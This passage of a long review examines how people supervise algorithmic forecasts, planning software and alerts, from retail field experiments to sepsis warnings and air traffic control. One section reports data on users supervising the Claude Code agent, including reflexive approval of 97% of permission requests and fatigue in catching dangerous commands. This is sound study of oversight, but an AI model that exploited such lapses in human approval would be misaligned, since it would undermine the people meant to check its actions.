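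Company politics can have a similar effect. Fildes and colleagues cite an earlier survey at a multinational company in which 92% of forecasters thought that politics influenced their forecasts. A sales manager who wants plenty of stock may push for a high forecast, while a finance manager pushes for a low one. Planners also have a reason to change some forecasts just to be seen doing so, since a planner who accepts every forecast may look unnecessary. Someone who sees only the final number can't tell whether it reflects these motives or an honest error.

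### What researchers saw in planning meetings

Fildes and colleagues also observed that each of the four companies held regular meetings where staff from forecasting, marketing, production and sales reviewed the software's forecasts and agreed on final ones. The staff discussed promotions, weather, stock and news from customers but did not estimate the effect of each separately, so they could easily count one event twice. For example, if marketing adds 20% for a promotion and sales adds 15% for a large customer order that the promotion caused, the forecast includes the same demand twice.

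The planners also had little chance to learn from their mistakes. Their screens did not clearly show past errors or whether earlier changes had helped. Three of the systems let planners write notes, but they did so too irregularly for the notes to help them explain their past changes to the researchers. None of the companies reviewed why changes had gone in the wrong direction. The researchers recommend having planners choose a reason for their changes from a standard list, which might also discourage changes made without a good reason.

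In production planning, corrections that each look reasonable in the log can together make delays worse. IESE Insight's *Don't let "planning bullwhip" sting your performance* describes Oerlikon Contraves, a Swiss defence supplier that struggled to deliver on time although its planners kept rescheduling orders and updating lead times. Suppose a planner responds to several late jobs by raising the lead time in the system from four weeks to six. The software then starts every job two weeks earlier, so more jobs wait at the same machines and the actual lead time grows to six weeks or more. The planner sees more late jobs and raises the figure again.

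There is little research of this kind on production planning. Azani and colleagues searched for work published since 2000 and found more than 34,000 articles related to designing planning systems, but their final selection of papers on how people interact with these systems contained only 24. To fill the gap, they drew on research about forecasting and office software. That research suggests that ease of use matters most when people first decide whether to accept a system, while perceived usefulness mainly determines how much they later change its solutions. A company that evaluates new software after one month may therefore learn little about how planners will use it after a year.

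### People supervising AI agents

Companies that make AI agents also have records of how people supervise the agents' plans and actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code, the company's agent for writing and running software. At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they had turned on automatic approval.

People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic concludes that experienced users watch the work and step in when needed instead of approving each step, a move from management by consent towards management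 by exception.

Turning on automatic approval may increase interruptions even if the person pays less attention, because someone who approves each action can object at the prompt and has little need to interrupt. People who continue for 750 sessions may also differ from those who give up after ten. Not every interruption catches a mistake. In a sample of 500,000, users gave missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Claude itself sorted the reasons into groups, and privacy rules prevented Anthropic's researchers from checking the conversations by hand.

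Approval rates are just as hard to interpret. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, from August 2026, reports that users approve 97% of requests for permission. Approving that many is right if nearly all requests are harmless. Testing whether people notice a harmful request requires knowing which one is harmful. In a test published by Anthropic, 1,053 paid developers each received one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests. Only 13.6% refused it, as Willison (2026), a software developer, notes in a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's.

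According to Anthropic figures relayed by the software vendor Hyrax, people blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. This looks like alert fatigue, though paid testers may care less about damage than people working on their own files. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was introducing an automatic check that blocked 89% of the same commands. Willison accepts that constant approval requests don't keep people safe, but wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about protection from malicious instructions.

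Hyrax reports that users reject 39% of whole plans, a far higher rate than for single actions. Hyrax infers that developers read plans carefully and approve single actions by reflex. People may instead often reject sound plans because they would prefer different ones. The pilots and the students in the planning experiments also considered alternatives, and some pilots still chose the poor route, so a high rejection rate is not evidence that people catch dangerous plans.

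### Planners choose which items to change

In all of these records, planners choose which items to change, so comparing those items with the rest can make helpful changes look harmful. At the three manufacturers, planners' changes cut the median error of the forecasts they adjusted from more than 20% to about 16–18%. Those forecasts were still less accurate than the ones planners left alone, which had a median error of 13.6%, because planners had picked products that were harder to forecast.

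Fildes and colleagues avoided this mistake by comparing each final forecast with the software's original. This comparison still doesn't show how well planners would do on the forecasts they left alone, where they may know nothing useful. Researchers can find that out only by controlling where people may intervene, as Revilla and colleagues did in their field experiment.

Sales records can also make cuts look better than they were. Suppose the software forecasts 24 cases of strawberries and the planner cuts this to 12. The store receives 12 cases and sells out by noon. The log shows a forecast of 12 and sales of 12, so the cut looks perfectly accurate, although customers might have bought all 24. When an increase is too large, unsold strawberries show the error. Unless researchers correct for empty shelves, this effect may explain some of the apparent advantage of cuts over increases.

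A log may not show who made a decision. Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Lee (2025), in *Guiding supervisors in artificial intelligence-enabled forecasting*, studied a setting in which a planner can revise an AI forecast but a supervisor chooses which version to use. If the company stores only the final number, the record is the same whether the supervisor rejected a good revision or the planner never made one.

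### When a good response makes an alert look false

One advantage of studying forecasts is that changing them usually doesn't change what customers want. But acting on an alert is supposed to change what happens. If a planner is warned that a delivery will be late and persuades the supplier to send it sooner, it arrives on time and the warning looks like a false alarm.

Suppose a model issues late-delivery alerts for 100 deliveries, 40 of which would be late if nobody acted. The planner calls the suppliers about 70 of the deliveries, including 30 of those 40. Because of the calls, 24 of the 30 arrive on time. The other 6 arrive late, as do the 10 of the 40 that the planner didn't call about, so 16 deliveries are late in total. The model's precision is 16% if the company counts only the alerts for deliveries that arrived late, and 40% if it also counts the 24 that arrived on time because of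 the calls.

| What counts as a hit | Hits | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| The delivery would have been late without action | 40 | 40% |
| The delivery arrived late | 16 | 16% |
| The planner acted on the alert | 70 | 70% |

Only the first figure measures how good the alerts were, and the company can't read it directly from its log. If the company counts late arrivals, a planner who makes good use of the alerts lowers the model's measured precision from 40% to 16%. The same model would score 40% in an office where nobody called suppliers. A manager who sees 16% might raise the threshold or turn the alerts off, and the 24 late deliveries that the planner had prevented would return.

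The same error can get into the model. If the company retrains it on delivery records, those 24 deliveries count as on time. The model may learn that these suppliers are reliable and give their next orders lower scores. Without an alert, the planner doesn't call, and the deliveries arrive late again.

Looking only at the alerts the planner left alone doesn't fully solve this. Ten of those 30 deliveries were late, which gives a precision of 33%. That is closer to the truth but still too low, because the planner chose to call about the more doubtful deliveries. A better log would record what each supplier said. If the planner had noted "would have been late, now moved up" for the 24 rescued deliveries, the company could add them to the 16 late ones and get the correct total of 40. Suppliers don't always know or admit that they're running late, so the company could also hold back a random sample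 of alerts about cheap, easily replaced goods and see how many of those deliveries arrive late.

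## Field experiments on letting planners intervene

Planners in the workplace records chose which forecasts to change, whereas a company running a field experiment randomly selects where they may intervene. For example, a bakery chain with 200 products could let its planner change the forecasts for 100 of them, picked at random, but not for the other 100. Each group should then contain about the same number of products that are hard to forecast, so a difference in results too large to be chance must come from the permission to intervene.

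The comparison has to include every open product, even those the planner didn't touch. Suppose the average error is 20 loaves in the closed group and 19 in the open group, where the planner changed 20 of the 100 forecasts. Letting the planner intervene reduced the total error by 100 loaves, or 5 for each changed forecast. Leaving out the 80 unchanged forecasts would bring back the selection problem, because nobody knows which forecasts the planner would have changed in the closed group.

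Even with random assignment, a trial can make intervention look better than it would across the whole range, because a planner who may not touch half of the range has more time for the rest. People may also take time to start using a new power. The abstract of *Examining Behavioral Biases in Discretionary Pricing* describes a field experiment in which a pharmacy chain let local managers set prices, but they began doing so only after two months. A six-week trial would therefore have found no effect.

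### Fifteen forecasters and 1,888 products

Revilla and colleagues ran their experiment at a consumer-goods company that supplies one of China's largest online retailers. Software forecast the weekly demand for all 1,888 products that the retailer bought, over 50 weeks ending in April 2020. It worked in six steps:

1. Convert the retailer's product codes and look for missing data.
2. Estimate how much of the demand for each product comes from this retailer and from each region.
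3. Turn those shares into a forecast for the retailer.
4. Decide how much weight to give the company's own forecast and how much to give the retailer's.
5. Produce a forecast for the next 13 weeks.
6. Release it to guide production and distribution.

Fifteen forecasters, each with more than four years' experience, could correct the software using what they knew about promotions, displays or available stock. The researchers randomly assigned each product to one of three conditions. Nobody could intervene in the forecasts for 873 products. Forecasters could intervene at steps 2 and 4 for 746 products, and at all six steps for 269. The researchers capped the size of the last group to limit the forecasters' workload. The forecasters did not know the conditions or the aim of the study, but they knew that the company was recording their interventions.

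The table gives the average forecast error as a proportion of actual demand, so 0.50 means that forecasts were off by an average of half of what customers bought. The researchers adjusted the figures for differences in price, turnover and type of product. A product counted as new if it had been on sale for less than six months.

| Where people could intervene | Established, 13 weeks ahead | New, 13 weeks ahead | Established, 2 weeks ahead | New, 2 weeks ahead |
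|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steps | 1.59 | 1.05 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| Two steps | 1.35 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| All six steps | 0.78 | 2.23 | 0.55 | 1.99 |

Compared with no intervention, full intervention halved the long-range error for established products and more than doubled both errors for new ones. All three differences are statistically significant. For established products two weeks ahead, letting planners intervene at two steps worked best, and letting them intervene at the other four as well cancelled the gain. The paper's text reverses some of these comparisons. For example, it describes the long-range error for established products as lower with no intervention than with full intervention, which contradicts the paper's table.

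Revilla and colleagues think that forecasters can use their experience of a product's life cycle when the product has a long sales history, but see patterns in random noise when it has a short one. The experiment did not test this explanation. For new products, human intervention at two steps did about as well as no intervention, so the results do not show that all human input is harmful.

### One week in April 2020

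The analysis uses only the last of the 50 weeks, which fell in the early months of the Covid-19 pandemic. A disruption that week could have affected hundreds of products together, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent products would. Subgroups are also small. About 27% of the products were new, and if that share was the same in every condition, only about 73 new products had full intervention.

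It is also unclear how to read the 13-week figures. One passage suggests that they may be forecast demand divided by actual demand, so 1 would mean that forecasts were right on average. The main result would still hold, because full intervention would be closest to actual demand for established products (22% too low, compared with 59% too high for the software alone) and furthest from it for new ones.

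The cap limits how far a company can apply these results. Each forecaster could intervene fully on about 18 products (269 in total) and at two steps on about 50 more. Opening all six steps for the whole range would give each forecaster about 126 products to handle this way, and the extra work might take up the time that made the good results possible.

### Two trials with merchants of spare parts

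Profit is a more demanding test than accuracy, and two trials that measured it found opposite average effects from letting planners intervene. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, studied a retailer of replacement car parts. Its merchants, the people responsible for the product range, could overrule a data-driven tool's decisions about which products to remove from stores. Their overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% on average, though they increased profit on growing products and reduced it on mature and declining ones.

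Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025) reported a trial at a spare-parts chain with 24 merchants and 17,476 products. The merchants could change the demand forecast used by an inventory algorithm. According to *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, letting them do so raised profit by 4.92% on average, compared with leaving the algorithm alone.

The contrast may come partly from what the merchants could override. A merchant who hears that a chain of garages will start servicing a new van can raise the forecast for its brake pads, and the algorithm still calculates how much to stock. A merchant who overrides the final decision has to weigh demand, space and cost without the algorithm's help. But neither trial compared the two kinds of override in the same company at the same time, so differences in the tools, the products or the merchants could also be responsible.

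There is better evidence that the merchants in the later trial knew something the software didn't. Let ε be the software's error, its forecast minus true demand, and let η be the merchant's change. The error after the change is ε + η, and its variance, which measures how widely the errors scatter, is:

var(ε + η) = var(ε) + var(η) + 2cov(ε, η)

The term var(η) is the scatter that the changes add. The covariance cov(ε, η) is negative when merchants tend to cut forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low. Their changes reduce the total scatter only if the covariance is below −½var(η). A merchant with some useful knowledge can therefore still make forecasts worse if the changes are too erratic.

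In the trial, var(η) was about 2,361 and the covariance about −2,065, so the merchants' changes reduced the variance by about 1,770 (2 × 2,065 − 2,361). Very little of the improvement came from shifting all the forecasts up or down to correct a constant bias, which merchants could have done without special knowledge, because their average change was only 0.32.

The effect of merchants' overrides again depended on the product's life stage. Overrides cut the average squared error from 5.98 to 2.35 on 521 growth-stage products, after an adjustment for the number of stores, but barely changed it on the 16,955 established ones (2.26 without overrides and 2.25 with them). The profit gain was also significantly larger for growth-stage products.

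This seems to conflict with the harm that Revilla's forecasters did to new products. The merchants improved forecasts as well as profit, so the choice of measure can't explain the difference. The two groups of products may differ, though. Products usually enter the growth stage after launch, when there are some sales to interpret, whereas Revilla's new products had been on sale for under six months. A buyer of car parts may also know more about future demand than a forecaster of household goods does. A company would have to run a test on its own new products before applying either result.

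### Profit and forecast accuracy

Forecast accuracy and profit can move in opposite directions. In an invented example, a shop stocks exactly what it expects to sell. The software's forecast is 4 units too low for an alternator that earns €80 per sale and 10 too low for a bulb that earns €1. A merchant raises the alternator forecast by 2 and lowers the bulb forecast by 4. The total error grows from 14 units to 16, but the shop sells two more alternators and four fewer bulbs, and earns €156 more.

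In the spare-parts trial, overrides raised profit significantly more on products from large suppliers than on those from small ones, but the changes in forecast error were small and about the same for both groups. A manager who judged the merchants by forecast accuracy would have seen no reason to treat the two groups differently.

Kesavan and colleagues also ranked the products by their gross margin in the previous year (units sold times the margin per unit). The top 10% of products brought in 62% of the total, and the top 30% brought in 91%. Overrides significantly increased profit in each of the top three tenths of the ranking. They had no clear effect in the middle, and significantly reduced profit on products ranked between 20% and 40% from the bottom. The table shows how much of the total gain the chain would have kept by allowing overrides only on the products with the highest gross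 margin.

| Products open to overrides | Share of the total gain |
|---|---|
| Top 10% | 66% |
| Top 20% | 97% |
| Top 30% | 107% |
| Top 40% | 109% |
| All | 100% |

Limiting overrides to the top 30% of products would therefore have earned slightly more than allowing them everywhere, with far fewer products to review. These shares assume that each group's average result applies to every product in it, and the estimate for the top tenth, which dominates the total, is imprecise. The merchants did not limit their overrides this way themselves. Among established products, they overrode the forecast for 82% of those with high margins and 79% of those with low margins.

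Profit is also an imperfect measure, partly because it depends on what the company assumes about the cost of holding stock and the value of unsold parts. Kesavan and colleagues repeated the analysis with low and high holding costs, and again without counting any profit from leftover stock, and overrides were still more profitable. Profit also varies for many reasons unrelated to the merchant, so a trial needs many products to detect an effect. For a planner with a few dozen items, forecast error, preferably weighted by the cost of each error, may be the only measure that can give a clear result within a season.

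### Changing the screen at Zara

Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, studied what happened when the fashion retailer Zara changed the information managers saw on the screen but not their authority. In its clearance sales, software recommends a price each week for every category of clothing, and a manager for each country makes the final decision. A 2008 pilot raised clearance revenue by 5.8%. But in the winter sales of 2010, managers in countries where Zara owned the stores followed only 61% of the recommendations, and managers of franchises followed 46%.

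Many managers still used their old rule, which was to cut a price if the stock would otherwise outlast the sale. This clears the shelves but can lose money, because keeping the price higher sometimes brings in more revenue even if a few coats go unsold. The software's median recommendation was no price cut, while the managers' median cut was about 20%. The later a category was likely to sell out, the more often managers departed from the recommended price.

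The original screen displayed stock and speed of sales prominently, so in 2011 Zara added a revenue score, calculated as clearance revenue divided by the value of the initial stock at full price. The score had no significant effect on how often managers followed the software. In 2012, Zara placed each manager's score from the same week of the previous year beside the current one, and adherence among franchises rose by about 9.5 percentage points. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca suggest that managers could not interpret the score until they had something to compare it with.

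Zara changed the screens for every country at once instead of randomising the change, so the researchers compared franchises with countries where Zara owned the stores. Managers in those countries also had the new screens and had helped to improve them. The estimate is therefore the extra rise in adherence among franchises, and it is right only if adherence in the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Adherence rose by 15 points among franchise managers who had been in the lowest quarter and fell by almost 5 among those who had been in the top quarter. Some of that pattern could be chance, since people with an unusually low figure in one season tend to be nearer the average in the next.

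Revenue scores were also higher in 2013 than in 2010, though managers had gained three years of experience with the software by then. More importantly for oversight, adherence measures agreement, so a manager who accepted every price, including an absurd one, would score 100%. The pilot gives reason to think the recommendations were good on average, but a screen that persuades managers to follow good recommendations may also make them follow bad ones.

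### Predicting when people will depart from instructions

A company can also adapt the software to its users. In the warehouses of Alibaba, a Chinese online retailer, an algorithm tells workers which items to pack in which box and in what order. *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that workers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages. About three-quarters of the switches were to a larger box, and they increased packing time by 50%, according to researcher Christina Imdahl's slides on the study.

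Sun and colleagues distinguish two reasons why workers deviate from an algorithm's instructions. In an information deviation, the worker knows something the algorithm doesn't, for example that a soft toy can be squeezed into a gap. In a complexity deviation, the worker can't or won't carry out the instruction exactly, perhaps because seven items fit the box in only one arrangement.

They trained a model to predict which packages workers would move to a larger box, and changed the instructions for those packages in advance. They randomly assigned each order to the new algorithm or the old one. Among the packages the model flagged, the rate of switching to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%. Miller (2020), in *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making*, a university news report, put the possible saving at more than $2.6 million a year.

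Under the old algorithm, workers kept the prescribed box for about seven in ten of the packages the model flagged, so most of its predictions were wrong. The model was still useful because the packages it flagged were nearly seven times as likely as an average package to end up in a larger box.

A planning office could use the same method on overrides. If planners nearly always split large orders from one supplier, the software could propose two deliveries from the start, saving the planner a correction. But if planners split the orders out of habit, and each extra delivery costs €200, software trained to imitate them will make the habit permanent. The company would need to find out whether the splits save money before training the software on them.

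### Where to let people intervene

The results favour letting planners adjust long-range forecasts of established products and forecasts for high-margin parts, but not two-week forecasts of products launched in the past few months. Where planners do intervene, a company might start by letting them adjust only the one or two steps that use outside knowledge, such as estimating the effect of a promotion, and leave the rest to the software.

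It may also be possible to judge interventions one at a time. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024) ran two field experiments on pricing, with around 700,000 products at one of Europe's largest e-commerce companies. Some human interventions helped the company's results and others harmed them. An algorithm could predict which were likely to be poor, so the company could block those and keep the rest. For a planner's overrides, asking for a reason would be milder than blocking, and would not stop someone who has just heard about a strike that is missing from the model's data.

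Whichever rule a company chooses, it should still let planners intervene on a small random share of the items the rule closes to them, for the same reason that it audits unflagged orders. A rule based on last year's products may not suit this year's.

These trials provide only indirect evidence about whether people catch warnings. They mostly varied who had authority, what the screen displayed or what the software instructed, and none of them randomly varied an alert. Revilla's forecasters received signals about possible corrections at some steps, but the researchers did not compare forecasts with and without those signals. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment*, a field experiment on ordering in stores, is slightly more relevant. According to its abstract, managers often postponed an order when the software recommended one and rushed to order when it didn't. However, an order recommendation is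 routine advice, not a warning that something is wrong.

A direct test would show alerts for a random half of the orders, withhold them for the other half, and count the faulty orders that went through in each. At the wholesaler, 2% of orders are faulty. If alerts halved the share that went through, the trial would need about 2,300 orders in each half for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would take less than three nights and let through about 23 faulty orders that alerts would have stopped, at a cost of €1,000 each.

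## Alerts in hospitals, control rooms and other workplaces

Medical researchers have run trials like the one proposed for the wholesaler, showing an alert for some patients and withholding it for others. Hospitals also record who answered each alert and what happened to the patient, whereas few planning studies follow individual alerts through to their outcomes. Further evidence comes from air traffic control, computer security and child protection, and from two accident investigations that traced warnings nobody acted on.

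### Two systems for predicting sepsis

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection in which organs start to fail. Early antibiotics improve the chance of survival, so many hospitals use software that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis from the medical record. Epic, which makes hospital record software, released one such model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Johns Hopkins University developed another, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS).

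Researchers at the University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays. The model raised alerts in 6,971 of them, including 843 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis, and missed the other 1,709. Staff would have had to check about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. The researchers first reported this figure as 15 and corrected it in *Errors in Table 2 and Results* (2021).

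TREWS did much better in *Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS*, a two-year study of five hospitals by Henry, Adams and colleagues (2021). The table compares the two systems. The figure for answered Epic alerts comes from a different health system, described in the 2026 commentary *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*.

| | Epic's model | TREWS |
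|---|---|---|
| Hospital visits with sepsis | 7% | 2.1% |
| Visits with an alert | 18% | 6.7% |
| Sepsis cases with an alert | 33% | 82% |
| Precision | 12% | 25% |
| Alerts that staff answered | 13% | 89% |

Precision understates the difference between the two systems, because sepsis was rarer in the TREWS hospitals. A TREWS alert multiplied the odds that a patient had sepsis by about 16, while an alert from Epic's model only doubled them.

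The two studies used different patients and different definitions of sepsis, so the comparison is rough. Definitions also explain part of a dispute between Michigan and Epic, which reported better results. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified cases from billing codes, which the Michigan team considered too imprecise. A planning company faces the same problem when it compares late-delivery alerts from two vendors, because one may count a delivery as late when it misses the promised date and the other only when the delay stops production.

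Many of the Epic model's hits gave doctors no new information. Only 183 of the 843 hits were for patients who had not received antibiotics in time, or about one in every 38 alerts. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors* (2024) suggests that the model may simply detect doctors' suspicions, because it uses blood tests and antibiotics that appear in the record only after a doctor suspects sepsis. The 2026 commentary reports that the model distinguished high-risk patients 87% of the time with all the data, 63% with data from before doctors suspected sepsis, and 53% with data from before they ordered a blood culture, compared with 50% for guessing.

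A late-delivery model could have the same fault if its inputs included the planner's notes or requests to speed up an order. A company could check for this by counting only the hits that came before the planner's first action on the order.

### The updated sepsis model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 visits at four US health systems. The new version was better than the first at every site. With thresholds that caught 60% of cases, its precision ranged from 13% to 26%, compared with 7% to 14% for the old version. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations were using the new version, but more than 100 still used the old one.

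A threshold of 14 caught 60% of sepsis cases at Michigan. At Emory, a group of hospitals in Atlanta, a threshold of 37 caught the same share, so Michigan would have missed more cases if it had copied Emory's threshold. Precision also varied, and base rates alone don't explain why. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, 1.8% of the visits analysed involved sepsis, and 20% of alerts were right. Sepsis was more than twice as common at Michigan, but only 13% of alerts were right because the model flagged far more patients without sepsis. A retailer that uses one threshold in all its regions could have the same problem.

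The number of false alarms also depends on how soon a problem has to follow an alert for the alert to count as correct. Staff had to check 4 to 8 alerts for each correct one when any sepsis during the hospital stay counted, but 21 to 35 when only sepsis within the next 12 hours did. Similarly, an alert that a supplier will be late "at some point this quarter" may usually be right and still not help a planner with tomorrow's order.

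Wong and colleagues also simulated a rule that silenced repeat alerts about the same patient for eight hours. This greatly reduced the number of alerts but did not make them more accurate. The model's scores were unreliable at the start of a visit, until a blood count was available. Between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases met the criteria before the model could give a usable score, and the researchers left these cases out of the results. They did not test whether the new version saved lives.

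### What happened to each alert

The TREWS study recorded what clinicians did after an alert. They could open it, see the model's analysis and enter whether they thought the patient had sepsis. The study's figures show at which steps the system or staff missed some of the 9,805 cases of sepsis. The two middle figures are estimates from the published percentages.

| Outcome | Cases of sepsis |
|---|---|
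| No alert | 1,772 |
| Alert, but no evaluation | About 440 |
| Clinician dismissed the alert | About 2,200 |
| Clinician confirmed the alert | 5,388 |

Unanswered alerts were therefore the smallest problem, since clinicians dismissed five times as many correct alerts as they left unanswered. Some of these dismissals may have been right, because the question was whether the patient had sepsis at that moment. Clinicians could also dismiss an alert and still treat the patient.

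Clinicians also filtered out many false alarms. By the study's definition, about half of the patients they confirmed had sepsis, compared with a quarter of those TREWS flagged. This is the trade-off in the theory of two detectors, where a second check raises precision but rejects some correct alerts.

Staff evaluated 53% of alerts within an hour and 73% within three hours. They were less likely to answer promptly after many alerts in the previous 24 hours, which is consistent with alert fatigue but could also reflect busy wards. Emergency staff and people who had recently used the system were more likely to answer. Clinicians dismissed correct alerts more often in the evening and at night, and when the patient lacked the usual symptoms.

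A planning company can build the same table for its stockouts to see whether to spend money on the model, on staffing or on the evidence displayed with each alert. The 89% response rate would not transfer, since few planners face life-threatening emergencies. Henry and colleagues credit that rate partly to the system's accuracy and partly to its place in software that clinicians already used. One of the study's two senior researchers is also affiliated with Bayesian Health, a company that sells such systems.

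### Why prompt responses may not explain better outcomes

Adams and colleagues (2022) compared sepsis patients whose clinicians confirmed a TREWS alert within three hours with those whose clinicians did not. According to *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a 2026 review, the study included 6,877 patients, and mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower with prompt confirmation after adjustment for other differences. That is a relative reduction of 18.7%, which implies mortality of about 14% with prompt confirmation and 18% without it.

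The result does not prove that the alert saved lives, because clinicians decided which alerts to confirm. The same pattern could appear even if the alert did nothing. Suppose 600 patients have clear symptoms and a 10% chance of dying, while 400 have unclear symptoms and a 20% chance. Clinicians promptly confirm 80% of the clear cases and 30% of the unclear ones.

| | Clear cases | Unclear cases | Deaths | Mortality |
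|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt confirmation | 480 | 120 | 72 | 12% |
| No prompt confirmation | 120 | 280 | 68 | 17% |

Mortality is 5 points lower in the first group only because it contains more patients with clear symptoms. Researchers can correct for this by comparing patients with similar recorded symptoms, but they cannot correct for something a doctor noticed at the bedside and never wrote down. The bias can also work the other way, if doctors respond fastest to the patients closest to death.

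The TREWS records support this concern. Clinicians were more likely to dismiss correct alerts about severely ill patients with other acute problems, who were probably more likely to die anyway. Patients received antibiotics 1.85 hours sooner when clinicians confirmed the alert promptly. But a doctor who concludes that a patient has sepsis will both confirm the alert and order antibiotics, so the alert may not be why treatment was faster.

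Suppose stockouts are less common when planners answer late-delivery alerts within an hour. Planners may answer these alerts quickly because the suppliers are easy to reach, and such suppliers may also be more reliable, which could itself explain the difference. A randomised trial would avoid this problem.

### Trials that withheld alerts

Such trials remain rare for machine-learning alerts. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review, found 11 studies, only three of which measured real-world outcomes. One was a trial in Thailand that randomly assigned groups of patients to a machine-learning alert or to standard care. With the alert, 68% of patients with sepsis received antibiotics within an hour, compared with about 60% without it. The trial is good evidence that an alert can speed up treatment, though the gain of about eight percentage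 points is modest.

Trials of alerts for acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, are larger. These alerts usually follow a fixed rule about rising creatinine, a waste product in the blood. The trials therefore test what happens after a computer detects a problem more than how well it predicts one.

*For Whom the Bell Tolls*, a review of kidney alerts, describes the first randomised trial of them, at the University of Pennsylvania. The 1,201 patients with alerts did no better than the 1,192 without them. With alerts, doctors consulted kidney specialists no more often and prescribed just as many drugs that can harm the kidneys, so the alert seems to have changed little.

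In *Electronic Health Record Alerts for Acute Kidney Injury*, Wilson and colleagues (2021) repeated the test with 6,030 patients at six US hospitals. Within 14 days, 21.3% of patients with alerts and 20.9% of those without had got worse, needed dialysis or died. At the two non-teaching hospitals, 15.6% of patients with alerts died, compared with 8.6% of those without. The researchers could not explain this difference, which came from only 765 patients and may be due to chance. Still, it is a reason for companies not to assume that an extra alert is harmless.

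An alert can also change what people do without improving the outcome. In a trial of 2,208 patients, Li, Wu and colleagues (*Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*, 2024) combined an alert with a set of recommended treatments. Doctors diagnosed and treated kidney injury more often, but patients' kidneys did not recover better. By contrast, *Impact of an Electronic Alert in Combination with a Care Bundle* reported fewer deaths after a South American hospital introduced a similar combination. That study compared patients before and after the change, and the later group included more mild cases, which may explain some of the difference.

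*Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) combined 13 studies covering 41,837 patients. Alerts were associated with less worsening of the injury but not with fewer deaths.

One possible reason is that creatinine rises only after the kidneys have been damaged, and doctors may have no treatment that reverses the damage. A late-delivery alert has the same weakness if no other supplier has stock. A company that counts only calls to suppliers might consider the alert a success even though the goods still arrive late, so it should also measure shortages.

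### Overridden drug alerts

Hospital software warns doctors about allergies, doses and interactions between medicines. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) reviewed earlier studies and found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of these alerts, meaning they prescribed the medicine despite the warning.

High override rates may reflect alert fatigue or poor alerts. *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients* (Nanji et al., 2014) therefore reports reviewers' judgments of a sample of overrides as well as the override rates. Doctors overrode about 78% of kidney-function alerts and 77% of allergy alerts. Reviewers considered only 12% of the sampled kidney-function overrides justified, but 92% of the allergy overrides.

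The two types of alert would look the same in a report of override rates, although one had a serious problem with ignored warnings and the other with unnecessary ones. Planning logs have the same limitation. Before deciding whether to retrain planners or remove an alert, a company could have an experienced buyer review 50 dismissals of each type, including what the planner could see at the time.

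### Conflict alerts in air traffic control

Air traffic controllers get a conflict alert when software predicts that two aircraft will come too close together. Investigators have partly blamed some collisions on the cry-wolf effect. In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) looked for the effect in radar records of 495 alerts. The share of false alerts was 45% overall and ranged from 28% to 58% across control centres.

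Air traffic controllers left more alerts unanswered at centres with more false alerts, but there was no evidence that they ignored true alerts or reacted to them more slowly. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009), an earlier version of this study with 497 alerts, also found no link between a centre's false alerts and how often aircraft came too close to each other.

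The researchers counted a change in an aircraft's path as a response. A controller who looked at a false alert and correctly left both aircraft alone would count as not responding, so false alerts can raise the non-response rate without reducing safety.

Controllers often acted before the alert. They were watching the same aircraft on radar, so they could check an alert immediately and did not depend on it. In some laboratory experiments, by contrast, false alarms slowed people down. Controllers relied on the system more but complied with it less when a conflict was hard to visualise, which is also when a false alert is hardest to recognise.

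The centres compared in the study may have differed in staff and traffic. Even at the worst centre, 42% of alerts were true, but false alarms can be much more common. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024) reports that experts judged 313 of 315 alerts in a West African system to be false over 11 months. The two true alerts were too few to measure whether controllers there responded to true alerts more slowly.

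A planner is in a similar position to the controllers only when the evidence is quick to check. A stock count beside the alert lets the planner dismiss a false alarm in seconds, but if checking the alert takes three phone calls, the findings from air traffic control offer little reassurance.

### Security analysts and harmless causes

Computer security analysts examine alerts about possible attacks. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 for *99% False Positives*, whose title reflects how common false alarms can seem. The analysts attributed many false alarms to what the researchers call benign triggers, where the software correctly detected unusual activity that had a legitimate cause, such as an administrator testing the network.

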